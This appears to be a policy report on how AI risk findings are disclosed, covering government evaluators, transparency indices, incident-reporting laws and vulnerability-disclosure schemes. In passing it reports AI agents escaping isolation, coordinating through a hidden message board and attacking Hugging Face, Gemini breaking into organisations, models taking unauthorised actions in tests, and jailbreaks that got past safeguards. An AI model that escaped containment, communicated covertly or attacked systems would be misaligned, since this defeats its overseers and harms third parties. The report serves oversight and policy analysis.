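In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished all 32 once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. A small company can use these findings to decide whether to improve its defences, and the description of the tests gives a criminal little practical help.

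An official could reply that Kimi K3 was an easy case because anyone can download and test the model, so the assessment revealed less than a report on an unreleased American model would. That is a reason to delay a report on an American model until the model is on sale, when users and attackers can begin testing it anyway, but not to withhold the report permanently if the danger remains.

Congress has also separated public findings from classified material. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex. The public part includes a warning that these models may behave differently from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Readers can act on this warning without seeing the annex.

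Both examples concern Chinese models, as did all three of METR's evaluations without company involvement. The simplest explanation is that testers can download these models without signing anything. But a government also has political and commercial reasons to publicise the faults of foreign rivals and keep quiet about those of its own companies. The published record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and either way it gives American readers a lopsided picture of where the danger lies.

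Outsiders cannot check conclusions published without the evidence behind them, a drawback that critics should accept. On 3 December, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and messages private, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). That may well be right, but anyone without the evidence has to take the White House's word for it. A bare conclusion from CAISSI would be more convincing if the unit did not report to the White House, even informally.

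Outside auditors are unlikely to fill this gap soon. The companies that signed Trump's voluntary safety accord in September agreed at the same December meeting to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors will work for the companies they monitor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The published milestones also include no commitment to publish the auditors' findings.

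### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI has kept publishing even though, like CAISI, it is part of a government and depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. In August 2026, it described how models had taken unauthorised actions during its own tests, an embarrassing incident it could have tried to keep quiet. In October, it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

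AISI's budget is about eight times CAISSI's annual allocation of $10 million, according to figures from the Associated Press. The larger budget helps explain how much AISI can test and write up, but not why CAISSI stopped publishing, since CAISSI was still running tests when officials told it to keep the results private.

In 2024, AISI said that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of its tests, and would limit what it published from proprietary or security-sensitive results. In May that year, it reported on five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple". It disclosed that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of the models it had tested, but not which companies had made them. Two years later, the Kimi K3 assessment included American models that were also left unnamed.

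Like METR's report on four developers, anonymised test results are more informative about the industry than about any single product. A customer using the product labelled "Purple" does not know that the finding applies to that product.

Readers also can't tell how many alarming results AISI has shared only with developers or other parts of the British government. Keeping a result private may be right while a developer fixes the fault, but AISI has no general legal duty to publish it afterwards. AISI is an ordinary part of a government department, so ministers could stop its reports much as American officials stopped CAISI's.

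## Disclosure indices: what developers publish and leave out

While CAISI's reports remain halted, Americans who want to know about a model's dangers depend mostly on what its developer chooses to publish. Two indices compare how much developers publish, but they don't show whether a company that reports nothing about a risk is hiding a finding or never ran the test.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

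*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items about their flagship models, giving one point for each item a company disclosed adequately. Of these items, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

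The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote their own reports, half as many as the year before. For six others, the researchers compiled reports from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed on 89% of the items. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and clarifications raised the average score by almost ten points. A low score can therefore partly reflect how little effort a company put into the process.

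The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The editions are not directly comparable, because 55 items in the latest one are new, only nine are unchanged, and several of the rest are stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also entered for the first time, and all three scored below average. Still, some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

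Seventeen items deal most directly with dangers. Five cover risks, five cover safeguards and seven cover monitoring after release, including safe harbour for researchers and reporting of security and misuse incidents. The table shows selected companies' points, calculated from the percentages Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) | Monitoring (of 7) | These items (of 17) | Whole index (of 100) |
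|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 95 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 46 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 39 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 41 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Average of all 13 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 41 |

OpenAI ranks below Google on the whole index but gets twice as many points on these items, so the overall score is a poor guide to which developers disclose dangers. IBM's score is also less reassuring than it looks, because IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, which suggests that it is much smaller than the models that worry safety researchers most.

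Companies disclose less as the questions get more specific. Nine of the 13 list the risks they considered, but only four published risk test results when they released the model. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Eight list their safeguards, and three give evidence that the safeguards work. By comparison, 12 published tests of what their models can do, which help sell the product.

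Some index items cover facts that another company holds, such as a cloud provider's energy use. A developer barred by contract from disclosing such a fact generally still gets the point if it is clear about the restriction. This rewards companies for revealing that a secrecy agreement exists, which is useful in itself, but the score alone doesn't show whether the developer disclosed the fact or only the restriction.

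### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they publish. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

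| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment, including outside testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F |

The experts found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that outside testing had finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

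The information-sharing grade covers more than information sharing. Only one of its ten indicators is about reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. Others measure whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company's view of that proposal is not evidence of what the company withholds.

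The date of the evidence also matters. By 3 June, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had broken into real organisations, but the first public report of any of these incidents came six weeks later. Google received its B- for information sharing in July, the same month it learned of the break-ins that it did not disclose until September.

### What a score cannot distinguish

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are true. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has much the same problem.

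Suppose that an index awards a point for publishing the results of risk tests. The three invented developers from earlier examples behave as follows:

| Developer | Tests | Published | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30, one of which found a serious danger | The other 29 results | Yes |
| Birch | 30, one of which found a serious danger | Nothing | No |
| Cedar | None | Nothing | No |

Readers can mistake Birch for a developer that never looked, as in Dye's model of silence. Alder does even better, because its long report earns the point on the index and readers have no reason to suspect that a result is missing.

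A report can also omit an important fact because nobody knows it yet. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026, could not have included the model's January break-in because Anthropic only discovered it in August.

An index that counts published documents cannot show whether the material developers withheld matters. An evaluator that has read that material can partly solve this problem by saying whether the omissions matter, as METR did for the redactions in its report on four developers.

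Disclosure indices lead companies to publish some information. During the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time. The indices' lists of items also help customers who don't know what to ask.

### A thin report: Grok 4.1

xAI published a safety report on its model Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's page references, it deals with biological, chemical and cyber risks in two pages. On the same subjects, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 has about 14 pages, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.7 about 16 and Meta's on Muse Spark about 35. Those models are newer, and length is a crude measure, but the difference is large.

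xAI did publish some results. On tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, Grok 4.1 performed about as well as its predecessor, Grok 4. In cybersecurity it was similar to other leading models and well below human experts.

The report gave the model's scores but did not assign it a risk level under xAI's own safety framework. Readers therefore cannot tell whether xAI considered the scores dangerous or what it would have done if they had been higher. The report also had no data on whether the model could automate AI research. One of the institute's experts said that xAI's risk assessment had "gaping holes".

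In its report, Meta said that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". A regulator can see from this that the public's protection depends on those safeguards. Because the statement gives an attacker no method for defeating them, fear of misuse is a weak reason to leave out a risk level.

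xAI may never have run the missing tests, or it may have run them and kept the results private. The institute's survey was a chance to explain, but xAI did not answer it, for the first time since the index began. Still, a thin report was an improvement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had assessed the earlier Grok 3, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that xAI shared no information about its model's risks or the steps it took to reduce them.

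### Developers' reasons for leaving things out

Wan and colleagues report the reasons companies gave for declining to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but do not name the companies. One said its staff were too busy, and another that it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third thought that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The results count against that last reason, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it, so they have more reason than ordinary consumers to demand details.

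Trade secrecy justifies withholding some items better than others. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. IBM discloses both, but it advertises its models as trustworthy and may gain more from openness than a company competing to build the most capable model. These reasons don't explain why a company would leave out the conclusion of a risk test, which seldom helps a rival build anything. Wan and colleagues suggest that admitting to risks could make lawsuits more likely, which would give companies a commercial reason to hide what affected parties need to know.

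Anthropic and Google cite misuse and security as reasons for withholding some items. Yet both disclosed enough about their protection against model theft to earn the point for that item. Wan and colleagues accept that disclosure can involve difficult trade-offs, but think a company can disclose what this item requires with little or no loss of security. For instance, a company can state that it limits which employees can copy a model without saying how its access controls work.

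### Who should receive what

In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share so that outsiders can see the risks from frontier models. That January, it had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers should give assurances about models they use only internally. The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't cover these models because it scores only those that companies have released. METR also accepted that developers need not share everything, because transparency can conflict with security.

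The conflict is smaller if different audiences receive different information. The table, which is an illustration and not METR's list, applies the earlier distinction between a danger and the method of causing it.

| Information | Public | Evaluators | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and subject of every risk test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main conclusion of each test | Yes, after a delay if a fault needs repair | Yes | Yes |
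| Full results and records of the model's behaviour | Summary | Yes | On request |
| How a safeguard works | General description | Yes, in confidence | If needed to judge the risk |
| Prompts or code that cause harm | No | Only those testing the repair | Only the agency responsible for that danger |

The first row, which amounts to a public register of tests, would do the most to fix the indices' main weakness. Alder's report would list 30 tests but only 29 results, and Birch could no longer be mistaken for Cedar. A dishonest developer could still leave a test off the list, so an evaluator would need to check the list against the developer's internal records.

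## Legal texts: duties to report, and who receives the reports

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) require developers to report the most serious AI incidents to a public office. But the American laws define these incidents too narrowly to cover most of the 2026 break-ins, and none of the laws requires a developer to warn the victim or other developers.

### What counts as a reportable incident

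California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

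The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds fixed deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

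The table summarises the duties. Its sources are the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European act and code.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
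| Reportable incident | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or catastrophic damage | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay under the act, 2 to 15 days under the code |
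| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in 24-hour cases | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
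| What the recipient must keep secret | Reports are exempt from public-records requests. The annual summary must be anonymous and omit trade secrets and security details | The same | Trade secrets and other confidential information |

New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
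2. A catastrophic risk, as defined in the whistleblower rules (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

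The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could design a pathogen, the developer would have no incident to report to California until somebody was hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

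An alarming test result does not count as an incident under either state's law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a model. For models they use internally, they send summaries to the state, normally every three months, and the state can keep these from the public. If a developer cancels a release because of a bad test result, its customers may never learn the reason.

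European law covers more kinds of harm but is less clear about what triggers the duty to report. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidelines that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* criticises the code for leaving the reporting criteria open. The deadlines are more precise. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

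In November 2025 the Commission published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies a little more willing to file before they know who was at fault.

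The European penalties are much larger. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while California could demand at most $1 million for one unreported incident. A company that expected to lose a large customer over the news might find the Californian fine cheaper than reporting. The American penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must still report, but they face no fine under either act if they don't.

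### What happens to a report

California's form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report. The office or the attorney general may then send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office can send reports to other government bodies.

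Neither law requires officials to pass information to a hospital at risk or to issue their own warning, though the exemption from public-records requests doesn't stop them from issuing one. Before forwarding a report, California's officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets and security. New York's law has more room to expand, because its new office may consider further requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols".

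Each state will also produce an annual summary of the incidents its officials have reviewed, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. California's first summary could truthfully report no critical safety incidents for 2026, because a break-in that injures nobody usually falls outside the definition. Readers who didn't know the definition would badly misunderstand what happened that year.

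California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a model misbehaved on a military network and the contract prohibited disclosure, California could not fine the developer for not reporting it. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but classification rules would still apply.

### What developers may cut from public documents

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer redact its published safety documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years.

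How useful this is depends on the wording of the justification. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer with the faulty filter, cuts a passage about the fault from its report:

- "Removed for security reasons" gives Cedar, which uses the same filter, nothing to act on.
- "Removed: details of an unrepaired weakness in a filter for instructions hidden in documents" would lead Cedar to test its own filter, though it would also give attackers a hint.

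Alder can choose the first version if it can plausibly claim that the second would itself create a risk.

Neither state requires the developer to show the full text to anyone. The attorney general might obtain it through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem in a passage that nobody outside the company had read.

The European code protects better against unjustified redactions. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rule that a signatory must give the AI Office its report on each model with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials therefore see much more than officials in California, though European customers may see less than their Californian counterparts.

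### The audit in Illinois

Illinois gives one outsider, the independent auditor, access to the full text. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of California's bill required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young audit industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's legislators removed an audit requirement before they passed the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

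The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the process, which begins in 2028 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million:

1. Each year, the developer chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may make the auditor read these on its premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality.
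3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. It describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

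The developer may redact the audit report for the same reasons as its own documents. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may withhold the redacted parts from them too. If the auditor found that a passage in Alder's safety report concealed a serious fault, Alder could therefore cut the auditor's description of that passage. When METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions, it told readers whether the cuts mattered, but the act gives the auditor no right to do this.

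Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is accurate, but the auditor verifies compliance, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with an undemanding safety framework can pass by following it. The audit also covers only one section of the act, and the duty to report incidents is in another. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own incident procedures, but would not have to check whether it reported each incident to the state.

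The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct pressure on auditors. But an auditor can still lose next year's contract, as Gujarat's pollution auditors could under the old system.

Illinois defines a critical safety incident the same way as the other two states, and its 72-hour deadline and maximum fines match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin.

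### The laws applied to two incidents

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. There are no known injuries, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the state laws' deception category could apply. The agents' hidden message board and escapes might count as deception. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI.

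OpenAI could argue that escaping from a system is different from deceiving the people who run it, and that the attack did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. I doubt either argument would reassure a cautious lawyer, who could avoid the question by filing a short confidential report.

If the category applied, California's deadline was 4 August. New York's and Illinois's laws would have required a report by 23 July if they had been in force. The deadline might have been even earlier, because OpenAI staff had noticed a previous escape before the attack. A report on that escape could have warned officials that OpenAI's isolation was failing, but the officials would have had no duty to tell anyone else.

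Google learned of Gemini's three break-ins in July and says they did no damage. Nothing public suggests the model deceived Google. None of the state laws would have required a report.

The European code fits both incidents better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and both companies have signed it. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. Google's deadline would have passed by 5 August at the latest, more than six weeks before it publicly confirmed the break-ins.

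Both companies would have had defences, though. The AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether that includes a test that reached real companies by accident. Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved, and it could argue that a break-in without damage is not serious.

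| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Google and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable: by 4 August, to the Office of Emergency Services | No report required |
| RAISE Act, if in force | Arguable: by 23 July, to the Department of Financial Services | No report required |
| Illinois's SB 315, if in force | Arguable: by 23 July, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | No report required |
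| AI Act and code | Arguable: by 25 July, to the AI Office | Arguable: by 5 August at the latest, to the AI Office |
| Duty to tell the victim | None | None |
| Duty to tell other developers | None | None |

Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because such reports are exempt from public-records requests.

### Evaluators, victims and other developers

None of these laws requires evaluators to report incidents, so any duty to report the break-ins during Irregular's tests fell on the developers. Evaluators can use the states' reporting channels as members of the public, but officials do not have to review reports from the public.

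An evaluator that volunteers a report could also breach its NDA. OpenAI's contract has an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but it does not cover reports that the law merely permits. A legal duty to report would therefore give evaluators more freedom to speak than an optional channel does. SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect the evaluator either, because legislators removed contractors from the rules' coverage.

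Victims may have rights under other laws. Data-breach laws, for example, often require notice to people whose records an intruder has taken, but this duty falls mostly on the organisation that held the records, which has to notice the intrusion first. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts, so a hospital could not sue a developer under them for failing to file a report.

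Other developers can learn something from the annual summaries, but these may arrive a year after an incident and leave out the details needed to find the same fault.

### The White House accord

Federal policy relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but is not enforceable in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. A few days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

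The clearest sign of monitoring since then is the companies' December commitment to hire auditors, who could start work a year before the audits in Illinois. But a company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment, and its auditor's findings may stay private. Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit, and the public will see at least a redacted report.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

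A developer that has only 72 hours to report and fears a fine may report every odd result, and officials could miss the serious ones. NASA's aviation system shows that a well-staffed office can handle many reports. For now, the state definitions make under-reporting more likely than over-reporting. Developers can also amend a report later, so an early mistake need not mislead officials for long.

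Leaks are a more serious concern, because an office that collects reports of dangerous faults is an attractive target for spies and criminals. California's legislators accepted this when they exempted the reports from public-records requests. The short form limits the damage from a leak, since a developer can describe an incident without explaining how to repeat it. However, officials may have to ask for technical details before they can give a useful warning.

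Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for problems, as the economic models predict. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting deception that a developer provokes in a test designed to provoke it. Developers can therefore test for deception without having to report it, but officials may not learn the results promptly. The exemption does not protect a developer that searches its old logs, as Anthropic did in July. If a developer doesn't search, California's 15-day reporting period does not start. A duty to search logs after a known incident elsewhere would reduce the incentive not to search, but none of the three states imposes one.

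The last objection is that state laws interfere with federal policy. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. The second view seems more accurate for incident reports, because the definitions match and a developer can comply by sending much the same report to each state within 72 hours. The Illinois audit adds a larger burden.

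The states have also planned for federal rules. California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, even if the state then receives no report. New York would still require a copy. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required comparable audits.

In December 2025 President Trump tried to stop such laws with an executive order that sought to limit states' authority over AI and put their federal broadband funding at risk, according to Government Technology. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois went ahead anyway. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, compared the bill to the safeguards governments had built for cars and air travel, the Daily Herald reported.

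The draft House bill of June 2026 would have overridden the state laws for three years, but Congress had passed no such law by October. Until January 2027, California is the only one of the three states that can enforce its reporting rules, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and has not announced a fine for an unreported incident. The lack of penalties is not evidence that developers are complying, because few incidents are clearly covered and the reports are confidential.

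## Sharing schemes: how restricted findings can reach those who need them

Officials who receive incident reports don't have to pass them on to a hospital or another developer. Software security already has a scheme for warning outsiders, and in July 2026 the US government added a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to it. Neither frees an evaluator from an NDA, and the designs that would are still proposals.

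### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and its deadlines

The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs a programme for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets out its five steps:

1. Researchers and makers send reports to CISA, whose staff also search open sources for flaws.
2. Analysts assess each report. Kendall Bean, whose team at Idaho National Laboratory supports CISA, explains in *Insights into the CVD Process* (2026) that they search old cases to make sure the flaw is new.
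3. An analyst puts the finder in touch with the maker, which works on a fix.
4. Where possible, users get time to install the fix.
5. CISA, the maker and the finder publish at the same time.

Some makers would rather never publish flaws in their products, so coordinators set deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet that deadline, it allows another 30 days for users to install the fix. If criminals are already using the flaw, makers get only seven days.

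In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires. It gives no technical details until later. This warns users early without showing anyone how to exploit the flaw.

A longer deadline gives criminals more time to find the flaw themselves. Suppose they have a 1% chance of finding it each day. The chance that they have found it is then 36% after 45 days (1 − 0.99⁴⁵) and 60% after 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 5%, the total chance reaches 36% in nine days. These figures are invented, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write an attack for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Deadlines set before such tools existed may therefore be too long.

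Finders have some protection from prosecution. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes a Justice Department policy under which federal prosecutors should decline to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. But any administration can change the policy, and companies can still sue and states can still prosecute. The scheme also depends on the finder being free to report, and an evaluator under an NDA often isn't.

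### Disclosure for flaws in AI models

The existing channel has already carried at least one warning about AI models. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two tricks that got past the safeguards of chatbots from several developers. One report could therefore reach companies that would not normally have told each other about the problem.

*To Err is AI* (Sean McGregor and colleagues, 2024) also describes a small trial of a scheme made for AI. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme paid for reports that showed a need to correct its public documentation. This is a practical definition of an AI flaw, because the panel could compare what the model did with what its makers had said about it. But the institute is unusually open and had invited the testers, so the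 trial is a poor guide to how a secretive developer would respond.

Longpre and colleagues propose sending each report to every developer it might affect. This would need a much larger coordinator, and nobody has tested the proposal on that scale.

AI flaws are also harder to fix than software flaws, because a patch usually closes the hole, while further training may only make an attack work less often. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so anyone who publishes a working attack at the 90-day deadline lets criminals use it on those copies indefinitely. For such models, it would be safer to disclose at the deadline that the flaw exists and how severe it is, and to share the prompts only with people working on defences.

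Disclosure schemes for software have no procedure for dangers that don't come from a flaw. For example, if a model helps amateurs make a pathogen because of its strong biology capabilities, there may be nothing to patch, and the right response could be to cancel the release.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, which President Trump created in Executive Order 14409, handles flaws that AI systems find in other software. The Treasury leads it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. It exists mainly because AI tools produce more reports than human analysts can check.

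A report should move through it as follows:

1. A company or researcher submits a flaw that an AI system has found. Participation is voluntary.
2. Gold Eagle's software screens the report and removes duplicates.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform, where finders, makers and coordinators work on a fix. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes this step and the one before it.
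4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first, and the clearinghouse passes the information to software makers and infrastructure operators.
5. The public learns about the flaw when the parties disclose it.

Early accounts disagreed about whether reports go first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) describes reports entering through VINCE and then going to Gold Eagle, while K&L Gates describes the reverse. CISA's August guidance supports K&L Gates's account. People who find flaws without AI should still report them directly to VINCE, which accepts anonymous reports.

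Gold Eagle's membership is mostly secret. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration had not identified the participating companies as of July, although Anthropic had said it would join. WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security information, also takes part. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), it promised to pass useful findings to its members and told them how to apply to join themselves. A small water utility could therefore hear about a flaw before the public does, while a hospital whose industry group does not take part might have to wait for publication.

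The rules on secrecy are also unclear. At the launch, officials were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Two weeks later, K&L Gates found no guidance on confidentiality or on how officials would set priorities. The institute that runs VINCE has a special legal form meant to make it a safe keeper of companies' secrets, but it must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Pentagon. Submitters may reasonably wonder whether military hackers could learn of a flaw before there is a fix.

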